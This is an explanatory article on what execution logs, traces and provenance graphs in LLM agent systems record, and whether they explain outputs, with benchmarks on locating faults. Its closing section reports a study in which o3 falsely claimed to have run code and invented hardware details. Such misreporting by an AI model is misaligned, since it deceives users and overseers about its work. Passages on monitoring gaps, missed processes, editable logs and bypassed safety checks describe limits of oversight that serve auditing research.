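# Logged internal state in memory-augmented language model systems: what it reveals and whether it explains an output

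## What these systems record, and what an explanation has to do

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most products built on language models now add other software. A search component fetches documents, a database keeps notes from earlier sessions, and interfaces to other programs let the model look up facts or carry out actions. A system is memory-augmented when its answers depend on stored information of this kind as well as on the user's message. Each component can record its steps, and engineers collect these records in a log, or trace, of what the system did while producing an output.

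Companies keep logs to find faults, auditors want them to reconstruct decisions, and a person who got a bad answer may want to know where it came from. A log that works well for finding faults can be of little use to that person, because even an exact record of what happened may not explain why the system gave one answer rather than another. Researchers disagree about how much such a record leaves unexplained.

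### The parts of the system

The model is almost always a transformer, a neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the fixed numbers that define the network. Researchers call this parametric memory. A model can use parametric memory to answer a question about cancelling orders without being given a document.

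In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a document collection before the model answers and places the best-matching passages in the model's input. It usually compares a vector for the query with a vector for each passage and selects the passages with the highest similarity scores. The model can still answer without using these passages.

An agent is a system in which the model's output determines the next step, such as a search. It keeps information between sessions in a memory store, which is a database outside the model. The agent writes short notes there during or after a conversation, and a later search retrieves some of them. The agent wrote most of these notes itself, so an old mistake can return as an input.

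The KV cache stores the key and value vectors that each layer computes for every token during attention. The model needs these vectors when it processes later tokens, and storing them saves it from computing them again. The cache fills during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt before generating anything, and many services reuse the cached vectors when several requests begin with the same text.

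In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. For a token with vector x, the layer's output is the sum of g_i(x) · E_i(x) over the chosen experts, where E_i(x) is expert i's output and g_i(x) is its weight from the router. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports that OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers, each with 64 experts, eight of which run for any token.

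A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, with the name of a program and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input.

### One request and its log

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "Can I cancel order 4417?" and the shop's assistant answers yes. This example and the log below are invented.

| Record | Content | Form |
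|---|---|---|
| Cache reuse | 1,180 prompt tokens reused, 96 computed afresh | numbers |
| Memory read | "Customer cancelled an order in March and got a refund within two days." | text |
| Retrieval | Shop policy: "Customers may cancel an order until it ships." Similarity 0.83 | text and a number |
| Tool call | get_order(4417) returned "packed, not shipped" | text |
| Expert choice | Layer 12, token "cancel": experts 7 and 41, weights 0.31 and 0.22 | numbers |
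| Cached state | Layer 20, token "shipped", value vector: 0.13, −1.02, 0.44 and 1,021 more | internal vector |
| Answer | "Yes. Order 4417 has not shipped yet, so you can still cancel it." | text |

Anyone can read the text entries. The numbers are legible too, but they mean little to a reader who does not know the mechanism, and nothing in the log identifies expert 41 as, for example, the expert on refunds. The cached state is unreadable without further analysis, and a working shop would be least likely to keep it because it is so large. If the model has 32 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token, the cached state for this prompt's 1,276 tokens contains about 84 million numbers.

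### Three questions for a log

The record may be inaccurate or incomplete. Perhaps the retriever returned four passages and the log kept only the best match, or the software shortened the March note before the model received it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for software that supervises agents, sets a minimum for action records that includes timestamps and sequence numbers, input summaries with references to the full inputs, the proposed action, the reason codes of any policy decision, details of the tool call, and output summaries with integrity checks. Records should also be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them. Practice seems to lag behind this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and tracing agent runs, and the descriptions of the logging systems among them mention no signing, attestation or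 other protection against later changes. Without such protection, the reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

The policy passage entered the prompt, and the answer agrees with it, but the assistant might have answered yes without it. The log contains only one run, with the passage present, which is not enough to determine whether the passage changed the output.

An explanation should also support prediction. Someone who understands why the assistant answered yes should be able to predict its answer when the input differs, for example when the tool returns "shipped" or when half the order has left the warehouse. This is more demanding than knowing which items had an effect. An engineer may establish that deleting the tool result turns the yes into a refusal to answer, and still not know what the assistant does with a half-shipped order.

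### Faithful and plausible, support and influence

Suppose the customer asks for a reason, and the assistant replies that the policy allows cancellation before shipping and that the order has not shipped. This explanation is plausible, meaning that it would convince most people. It is faithful only if the policy and the order status actually produced the answer. The model may instead have answered yes because most shops in its training data allow cancellations, and the reply would read the same either way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction and calls confusing the two properties dangerous. Its example is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, which learns to sound right but is not trained to reflect the model's reasoning. Where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case,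 according to the paper.

A second distinction is between support and influence. A logged item supports a claim if it is evidence for that claim, and it influences an output if the output would have differed without it. A person can check support by reading the items. The policy passage and the order status together justify the yes, but the note about March does not help justify it, since a past refund does not show that order 4417 is still in the building. The note may still have led the model to answer yes, and the policy passage may have made no difference. Wang and colleagues build their survey around this distinction and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

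The survey also sorts recorded relations by how each came into existence. The software around the agent emits "instrumented" relations directly, such as the fact that get_order ran and returned a result. A person or another model works out inferred relations afterwards. The claim that an item shaped an answer is always inferred, and establishing it takes replay, ablation (removing the item and running again), deliberate fault injection or tracking of how information flows. Declared relations come from the agent's own statements, such as a citation attached to the answer, and the survey ranks these as the weakest. A written chain of reasoning is also declared, because it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. A single log can contain all three kinds, so one accuracy figure for the whole log would hide differences in their reliability.

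### Three levels of causal claim

Claims about influence are causal claims, and some causal claims need more evidence than others. Engmann and colleagues sort claims about language models using the causal hierarchy of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation.

A claim of association is about which things occur together in observed data. Suppose the shop has logged 10,000 requests about cancellation, and the assistant answered yes in 80 per cent of the runs with the policy passage and 50 per cent of the runs without it. An analyst can compute this difference from the logs alone, but it does not show that the passage caused the assistant to answer yes. Customers who phrase their question clearly may be more likely both to trigger the right search and to have a simple order.

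A claim of intervention is about what happens when somebody changes the system. The shop could take 500 of those requests, delete the passage from each prompt, run the model again and count the changed answers. The count would support a claim about the passage's effect across those 500 requests.

A counterfactual claim concerns one case, such as whether this customer would have got a different answer about order 4417 if the passage had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. If the deletion test changes 50 of 500 answers, that doesn't show whether this answer is one of the 50. To find out, an engineer has to rerun this request without the passage, keeping the other inputs and the random choices of the original run fixed. A customer with a complaint usually wants to know the counterfactual, but logs alone show only the association.

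### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers debated a version of this problem in which the recorded quantity was the attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with the BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state vector h_t for each word. An attention step then gives each position a weight α_t. The weights add up to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted sum h_α = Σ α_t h_t. A heat map of the weights over the text appears to show which words mattered, and many papers had presented the weights that way.

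Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the picture were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how quickly the prediction moves as an input word changes, and with leave-one-out, which measures how far the prediction shifts when a word is deleted. They scored the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no correspondence. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 against gradients and about 0.3 against leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts it was around 0.1. A much simpler network, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone, reached about 0.65 against gradients on the same film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states explain the low agreement. Each hidden state may carry information from the whole text, so a weight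 on the position of "waste" is not necessarily a weight on the word itself.

If an attention map is faithful, the map and the prediction should also change together. To test this, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and the prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 on classification tasks. For many texts, the difference was close to the mathematical maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the constructed ones highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 (strongly negative) with both. The main exception was a set of hospital notes on diabetes, where moving attention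 to other words did change the output for patients with the disease, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the constructed weights. They argued that the network learns the component that produces attention weights together with its other parts, and that Jain and Wallace broke this link by choosing new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and when 179 weights feed a single yes-or-no score, it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result. A heat map could also be one valid explanation without being the only one.

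They proposed four tests:

- Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the weights so that every word counted equally. On a news classification task the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Attention does almost nothing there, so the task cannot show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.
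- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences the weights were stable. For patients without diabetes they already varied a good deal, which makes the constructed alternatives look less remarkable.
- They gave the learned weights to a small network that sees each word without its neighbours. On IMDB this network scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, so the weights carry some information about which words matter.
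- They trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention away. The training objective was TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b): the distance between the two models' predictions, minus λ times the divergence between their attention weights.

The last test gave evidence against attention as an explanation. On IMDB, the second model scored 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different attention weights. But its weights could not be made to differ from the original's as much as the hand-constructed weights did, and they usually worked poorly in the small network, which scored 0.700 on IMDB with them, worse than with equal weights. On the anaemia notes, they worked as well as the original weights.

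Both pairs of researchers agree that different attention weights can accompany the same prediction, and that a high weight on a word therefore does not establish that the network made its prediction because of that word. They disagree about what this rules out. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they allow that attention may provide a plausible one. Attention weights are a good record of the attention step, since they are exact and complete for that step and the network does multiply by them. The doubts about them concern the other two questions, effect and prediction.

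Later work mostly added to the doubt about attention as explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them, which would let a developer deliberately produce a misleading attention map. It also notes that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention step. A transformer has many, so the 2019 figures can't be assumed to hold for current models. People still use attention to explain outputs, sometimes with a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights sentences in court cases by attention score, which in Pearl's terms is an observation, and then adds an intervention by removing the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

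Engmann and colleagues cite the dispute as a precedent for their own audit of recorded expert choices. They summarise it as showing that attention weights do not predict the effect of changing the inputs, which slightly overstates the result. The correlations on film reviews were weak, but they were statistically significant for nearly every review. An observational record can contain some information about effects and still be far too unreliable to explain a single answer.

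### The case for the trace

The best argument for logs is that they record what the whole system did, while explainability research has concentrated on the inside of the model, on attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) and individual neurons. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare a language model system to a computer, with the model as processor and the agent software as operating system. They argue that the behavioural trace is the more useful unit of explanation for a complete agent system. They would log which cached fragments the system reused or evicted and under what policy, which information it loaded word for word and which as a summary, every tool call with its arguments and result, and every request for permission with the decision and the resulting change.

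Order 4417 shows the appeal of this view. Suppose the parcel left the warehouse an hour before the customer wrote, but the order database had not been updated. The answer was wrong, but the tool-call entry contains the false status, so a programmer can fix the database the same afternoon. Months of studying the model's neurons would not find the fault, because the model handled its input correctly. The trace is also available when the model's owner keeps the weights secret, and a manager or a judge can read most of it. On this view, the expert choices and the cached vectors are the least important entries in the log.

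Lin and colleagues present no new experiments, so the claim rests on argument. Some evidence comes from *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), which converts raw traces into structured reports that separate what an agent committed to from the evidence available to it. Across three agent designs and two question-answering benchmarks, these reports matched human reference explanations much more closely than did explanations that a language model wrote directly. This comparison measured fidelity to the trace as people understood it. It did not test whether the trace captured what drove the model's output, and the paper stresses that its method can explain only what the log recorded.

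Other papers treat the trace as a basis for accountability. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a causal chain from the human instruction to the final action, and lists as an open research question which kinds of record could provide accountability without full understanding of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log, among other things, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. If Wang and colleagues are right, a system cannot log that influence as it happens, so a developer who follows the advice will record either the agent's own account or the result of a later test. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) more modestly treats the study of recorded behaviour as a complement to the study of model internals, and proposes linking the two.

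Lin and colleagues want the trace to include why the system took each step, and they describe the result as an "auditable, replayable event stream". This is realistic for the control software. When a rule blocks a refund, the log can hold the rule, and anyone can apply it again to the same inputs. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends deterministic replay for this part of the system, but cautions that full replay of the model's probabilistic reasoning may be impractical. When the assistant says yes to the customer, the log holds the inputs, some intermediate numbers and the answer, but no rule connecting the inputs to the answer.

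## Recording a tool-using run and finding faults in the record

Most agent software records a run as a set of spans. A span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It has an identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The spans form a tree with the user's request at the top. The format comes from web services, where the request from a single click can pass through dozens of programs on different machines and an engineer has to find the slow one.

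### One tool call as a tree of spans

A developer who wants spans adds a monitoring library to the application. The library opens a span just before the software calls the model or a tool, fills in fields such as the model's name, and closes the span when the reply arrives. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software monitoring, publishes conventions for naming these fields. The invented shop assistant's lookup of order 4417 could look like this (most of the field names also carry the prefix "gen_ai", left out here):

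```
invoke_agent shop-assistant        span a1, no parent, 0–2,310 ms
│     conversation.id: conv_88
├── chat shop-model                span b1, parent a1, 12–940 ms
│     provider.name: example_ai
│     usage.input_tokens: 1180
│     response.finish_reasons: ["tool_call"]
├── execute_tool get_order         span b2, parent a1, 951–1,030 ms
│   │ tool.call.id: call_7
│   │ tool.call.arguments: {"order": 4417}       (opt-in)
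│   │ tool.call.result: "packed, not shipped"    (opt-in)
│   └── GET /orders/4417           span c1, parent b2, 955–1,024 ms
│         http.response.status_code: 200
└── chat shop-model                span b3, parent a1, 1,041–2,296 ms
      usage.input_tokens: 1276
      usage.cache_read.input_tokens: 1180
      response.finish_reasons: ["stop"]
```

In span b1, the model requested the get_order tool. The software ran the tool in b2, and the tool sent a web request to the order database in c1. In b3, the model received the earlier prompt again, plus 96 tokens for the tool request and its result, and wrote the answer.

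A real trace may contain much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields for every model call, the operation type and the provider. It recommends recording token counts, the temperature setting and the name of the model that actually replied. Recording the text of the prompt and answer is opt-in, partly because the text is likely to contain personal data. A library may also let its users shorten the text before storing it. With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that the assistant called a model twice, but would not include the customer's question or the reply.

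The list of retrieved documents is also opt-in, and the convention specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If the shop rewrites its cancellation policy in May, the identifier in an April trace may lead to the new wording. The provider field can be wrong, since many companies offer their models through a copy of OpenAI's interface and the library may have no way to identify whose model is behind it. The conventions include the random seed, which can help in replaying a run, but only if the request set one. According to OpenTelemetry, reusing the seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it.

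The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version. Version 1.37 reorganised the chat history because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span and fields for cached tokens, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span name for a tool call. OpenTelemetry has since moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository had no official release and the conventions were still labelled "Development". Libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should by default keep using the old names. Two traces that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore record the same fact under different names, so an analyst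 has to check their versions before comparing them.

### Why order in time does not show dependence

The tree records which operation started which. It does not record where each result went. Suppose the shop's software makes two tool calls before the assistant answers:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:01 | get_order(4417) | "packed, not shipped" |
| 10:02:02 | get_points(C-208) | 350 loyalty points |
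| 10:02:03 | Answer | "Yes. Order 4417 has not shipped yet, so you can still cancel it." |

The software displays the points in a corner of the web page and never passes them to the model. Only the result of get_order contributes to the answer, although get_points ran later. Both calls have the same parent in the span tree, and swapping their order would change only the timestamps. A reader who assumes that the last step before the answer caused it would wrongly pick get_points.

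To record dependence, engineers turn the trace into a provenance graph, in which each item has links to the operations that produced it and used it. Wang and colleagues, whose survey appeared in June 2026, begin by splitting log entries. "get_order(4417) returned 'packed, not shipped'" is one line in a log but two nodes in the graph. The call is something that happened, with an actor and a time interval, and the output is an item whose content a reader can compare with other content. Timestamps stay on the nodes and never become links. The survey allows nine kinds of link, which differ in what it takes to establish them:

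| Links | Meaning | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Update | A step read, produced or replaced an item | The software emits them, though some memory stores leave Update to inference |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Check whether the content came from the source |
| Trigger, Depend-on | Something caused a step to run, or shaped its arguments or behaviour | Remove it and replay, unless the software itself starts a step in response to an event |
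| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | One item is evidence for or against another, or makes it unusable | Compare the contents; Invalidate also requires knowing which source has authority and when |

In the shop example, a Generate link runs from get_order to the order status, and a Use link connects the status to the second model call. The loyalty points have no Use link to that call, so the graph rules them out as an input. If the software had put both results into the prompt, both would have Use links, and the graph alone would not show whether the points affected the call's output. Use links show only what could have shaped a step, so a Depend-on link needs the deletion test.

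### Rebuilding the graph from an old log

Many logs contain no links between results and later steps. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that reconstructs them afterwards from an ordinary chronological log, without any change to the agent. For each tool result e_j, the program collects a set K(e_j) of identifying strings, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. It then searches the arguments of every later call c_i and draws a link whenever they share a string:

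e_j → a_i if K(e_j) ∩ refs(c_i.args) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here a_i is the node for call c_i, and refs(c_i.args) is the set of references in its arguments. The condition j < i prevents a result from feeding a call that came before it.

Exact matches miss results that the agent rephrased, so the program also stores weaker matches, such as shared table columns or search terms, as candidates. A language model then proposes edits to the draft graph. The program accepts an edit only if it refers to existing nodes, preserves chronological order and keeps calls and items separate. The program keeps exact links, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable, so a reader can ignore the less certain ones.

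Wu and colleagues try this on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom whose electron has spin 3/2. The agent must compute the frequency of a hyperfine transition, a small energy jump caused by the interaction between the electron and the nucleus. In the reconstructed graph, a constant A depends on physical constants, the magnetic factors of the electron and proton, and the value of the wavefunction at the nucleus. Two energy calculations use A, and their results give the final frequency. A physicist can check this graph against the textbook method far more easily than they could check a sequence of tool responses.

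A string shared by two steps shows only that information could have passed from one to the other. In the shop example, the order record might contain the customer number C-208, and the rule would link it to the later call get_points(C-208). But the assistant may have taken the number from the customer's login details, which were in its prompt from the start. To measure how often such links are wrong, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figure. The calculation steps in the graph are all tool calls, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave out the model's last step, where it uses the tool results to write the answer.

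The prototype can also merge the graphs of several runs. It groups similar calls using a weighted similarity score based on features such as tool name, inputs and outputs, and position in the graph, then combines the links between the groups. In a gene-analysis task, the run with the best score went directly from two datasets to a joined table to the final analysis, while two lower-scoring runs took detours. Three runs are too few to establish that the detours lowered the scores, but a developer could test this by removing them.

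### Checking the application against the operating system

A span exists only if code reported it. In the shop's tree, span c1 is present because the web library also emits spans. When a coding agent issues one shell command, "run the tests", that command may start an interpreter, which starts a second program that reads source files, writes a report and contacts a server. The application's trace may contain only the first command. It may also contain a command that never ran, because the span records what the agent requested.

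The operating system separately records which processes start, which files change and which network connections open. This record doesn't identify agents or tool calls, so it can show that process 8120 wrote a file but not which agent requested the write. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) combine this record with the record of agent activity in one graph and label each piece of evidence with its origin. An earlier system, AgentSight, already joined agent activity to events in the Linux kernel, so Wong and Chen's contribution is mainly their caution about which joins to make.

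Matching by time alone is unsafe. Two sub-agents may run Python scripts in the same second, and a wrong match would blame one of them for what the other did. ExecWeave therefore works as follows for each command s in the agent's trace:

1. It opens a search window at the moment the agent declares the command. The window closes after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command.
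2. Within the window it looks for newly started processes that fit the command, by the program's name, the beginning of the command line or a matching list of arguments. These processes form the set K(s).
3. If K(s) contains exactly one process, it links the tool call to that process. Otherwise it makes no link.

In symbols, φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise, where ⊥ means that the program abstains. The program also gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 according to the type of match, but the score is not a probability and is never used to break a tie. It marks every such link as inferred and non-causal. Each finding takes the grade of its weakest supporting link, from A for a directly traced system call down to D for an inferred match and U for insufficient evidence.

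The rule fails when the monitoring misses agent A's process and agent B's similar process is the only candidate left. ExecWeave then links A's command to B's process with apparent confidence. Wong and Chen built this case deliberately, and ExecWeave made the false link. They also found that a simpler rule, which matches only the path of the program file, did just as well on their artificial test cases.

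Missed processes are common with the portable version of the monitor, which checks the list of running processes at intervals. Wong and Chen launched short-lived test processes, 30 for each combination of duration and interval, and counted how many the monitor saw:

| Requested pause in the process | Median measured duration | Checking interval | Processes seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
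| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Many useful commands finish in under a tenth of a second, so the absence of a process from this record is weak evidence that nothing ran. On Linux, a more thorough mode traces system calls and can assign file and network activity to a process, but it records that a file was opened, not which bytes the program read. Neither mode can record what happens inside a remote service, so when the shop's assistant calls a model hosted by another company, the local machine can record only the connection.

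Monitoring also slows the work. In paired runs that completed identical tasks, the portable monitor increased the running time by a median of 62 per cent on the longest task, from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds, and by 409 per cent on the shortest. These tasks involved unusually heavy file and process activity, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less. Still, a company would probably turn the monitor on to investigate a problem rather than leave it running for every customer.

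The one test on a real agent system used AutoGen, a framework in which several agents exchange messages, with a small model running on the same computer. ExecWeave captured four model requests, four responses and the network connection to the model. It also matched three agent references to a process, which was the same one each time. Operating system data could therefore show that this process opened a connection, but not which of the agents in it was responsible.

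### How well models find the fault

A more complete trace is useful only if somebody can find the fault in it. Two benchmarks gave the first widely cited results. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces in which people had marked errors by type and location. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

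The models in both tests are now old, and the correct answers depend on human judgement. To label the decisive step in Who&When, an annotator reads a log and has to guess what would have happened if a step had been corrected. Later datasets test more of these guesses directly. According to Wang and colleagues, AgenTracer labels responsible steps by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults.

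Inserted faults have a known type and place, which makes scoring more objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues published a benchmark of such faults in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026). They ran five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a book-writing system, on five inputs each. They then repeated every run with each of ten faults, such as a tool that returns an error, a reply delayed by about 15 seconds or a request sent to the wrong agent. This gave 275 traces, including the fault-free runs. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B. Before testing, the researchers removed every marker of the inserted fault and checked that the fault had left a visible difference from the fault-free run.

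Five language models then read one trace at a time and ranked the possible faults. Random guessing among the eleven conditions would be about 9 per cent accurate. The four smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, ranked the correct fault first in 14 to 19 per cent of faulty traces, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 25 per cent. In the 225 traces with a marked fault location, the models' first guess at the component was right in 20 to 31 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the best result for getting both the type and the component right, at 22 per cent.

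The averages hide large differences between faults. The next table gives the number of traces, out of 25, in which the correct answer was among a model's first three guesses. The last row counts the fault-free runs that the model identified as fault-free.

| Inserted fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
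| Slow reply from another agent | 13 | 7 |
| Slow tool | 9 | 11 |
| Same tool call repeated | 6 | 2 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized text added to the model's input | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted tool output | 5 | 4 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | 24 | 22 |

The models nearly always find the fault when the trace contains an error message. The condensed trace also contains enough evidence to identify a repeated tool call, because it prints how many times each identical call occurred. A short program could flag three identical calls, yet DeepSeek-v4-pro included this fault among its guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a program, so their scores describe how well these particular models read traces. More capable models or simple rules may do better.

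Other faults are difficult to find because the trace lacks the information needed to recognize them. A call to the wrong tool looks normal unless the reader knows which tool the agent meant to use. To test this, the researchers gave three of the smaller models a fault-free trace of the same input for comparison. Qwen3-14B then found oversized inputs 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. Corrupted outputs became slightly harder to find, and detection of bypassed safety checks did not improve. A forged "pass" looks the same as a genuine one, so the reader needs to know the policy and judge whether the request violated it.

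The result for bypassed checks needs some caution. In the benchmark, this fault means letting through a request that breaks the policy, but the paper's explanation for the lack of improvement is that the check also passes the harmless input in the comparison run. If the inputs were harmless, a reader had little to detect. The practical use of comparison traces is also uncertain, because a company investigating a real complaint seldom has a fault-free run with the same input and outside conditions.

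The length of the traces is a further obstacle. The median full trace has about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, more than several of the models can take in. The researchers therefore wrote a condensed version with one line per span, giving its duration, the size of its output and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro was about as accurate with the condensed version (25 per cent) as with the full one (22 per cent), and running it on all the traces cost $1.91 instead of $16.45. A second run of the same model on the same traces had almost the same overall accuracy but gave a different first guess in 48 per cent of cases, so an engineer who asks it about a single failure twice could easily get two different diagnoses.

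Much less is known about how well people find faults in these records. Who&When and TRAIL treat human annotations as the correct answers and do not score them, and Wong and Chen say they did not measure whether their graphs help anyone debug. A graph with clear arrows could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, which is one reason they insist on marking inferred links.

### What the benchmarks leave out

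The survey by Wang and colleagues catalogues benchmarks in 25 entries covering citations, tool use, memory, cooperation between agents, safety and debugging. It records whether each benchmark releases traces and whether it supplies correct answers for things like evidence, tool calls and memory. Most of the benchmarks test their own subject well, but none tests the whole provenance chain, from evidence through tools and memory to the final action and recovery from errors. A system could therefore do well in separate tests of citing documents and choosing tools without anyone checking whether the document it cited had shaped the tool call. The gap is particularly clear for errors that begin in stored memories, since neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory can be traced to its source.

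Researchers also lack agreed measures for the quality of a trace. The survey proposes four and explains what each would need:

- Trace completeness is the share of actual steps that the trace contains. It is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count missing entries by reading the log. A test would need a second, exhaustive recorder to compare against.
- Dependency coverage is the share of real dependencies that the graph contains. Researchers can measure it by changing each candidate input and replaying the step, at the cost of one replay per candidate.
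- Provenance accuracy concerns whether the recorded links are correct, and requires a set of known correct links like the 234 that Wu and colleagues marked.
- Temporal consistency concerns contradictions within the graph, such as an agent using an item after a later record had invalidated it. A program can check this from the graph alone.

These findings come from a selective review, in which the researchers started with 15 works and followed citations in both directions. Nobody outside the team repeated their coding. Of the 71 works reviewed, 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are unrefereed preprints and three are standards or specifications. The preprints are concentrated in monitoring and runtime control, where the researchers found the largest gaps, so there may be a better system that the review missed.

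### How a record came about and who could change it

Wang and colleagues attach two attributes to the records in a provenance graph, because links that look identical may deserve very different levels of trust. The first attribute, origin, marks a link as instrumented, inferred, declared or derived, where derived means that a program computed the link from the rest of the graph. ExecWeave's link between a command and a process is inferred, even though the software on both sides emitted its own records directly.

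The second attribute, assurance, concerns what happened to the record after the software wrote it. The survey distinguishes three levels. A trace that is merely logged sits in a file or database, and whoever controls the storage can edit it. A tamper-evident trace makes later edits detectable. One common method gives each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks every hash after it. An attested trace adds evidence of what produced it, such as a signature from protected hardware confirming which software was running. No logging system in the survey is reported to go above the first level, though some recent papers argue for more.

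The attributes vary independently. An agent's false explanation remains false after somebody signs it, and a company may be able to rewrite the file that holds an accurate tool record. The lower level is usually enough for debugging, since an engineer has no reason to falsify her own logs. It is a more serious weakness when a customer disputes a decision or a law requires the company to keep records, because the company then controls the evidence about its own conduct.

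ExecWeave stores content under SHA-256 hashes and keeps a manifest, a list that users can check to see whether a file has changed. Wong and Chen point out that this does not stop a determined attacker if the files and the manifest are stored in the same writable location, because anyone who can change a file can also recompute its entry. Sending the hashes to an outside party during the run would expose such a change, but it would not reveal a process that the monitor missed.

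## Checking an agent's account of itself against its logs

An agent also gives its own account of a run. It may write "I ran the tests" in an answer, and many current models write long passages of reasoning before they act. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rank such accounts below anything the surrounding software records. A log can expose some false accounts, but it is much less useful for finding out why an agent acted.

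### A model that claimed to have run code

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. The lab generated test conversations automatically and searched the transcripts with Docent, its analysis software. Transluce found that the model frequently claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so.

A summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, lists several of these claims from the study. In one conversation, o3 said it had measured a running time outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. It described the computer as a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, and gave the version numbers of the operating system and Python. Elsewhere it reported details of a Python session that did not exist. When a user asked for a random prime number, it invented the steps it claimed to have taken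 and then made excuses for the errors. Transluce saw the same behaviour in the older models o1 and o3-mini.

Anyone with the log could quickly refute these claims, because the log of a run without a code tool contains no tool calls. Someone who sees only the answer can't make this check, and the details about the laptop make the story more convincing. Transluce found the fabrications in conversations it had generated for testing, so the study doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

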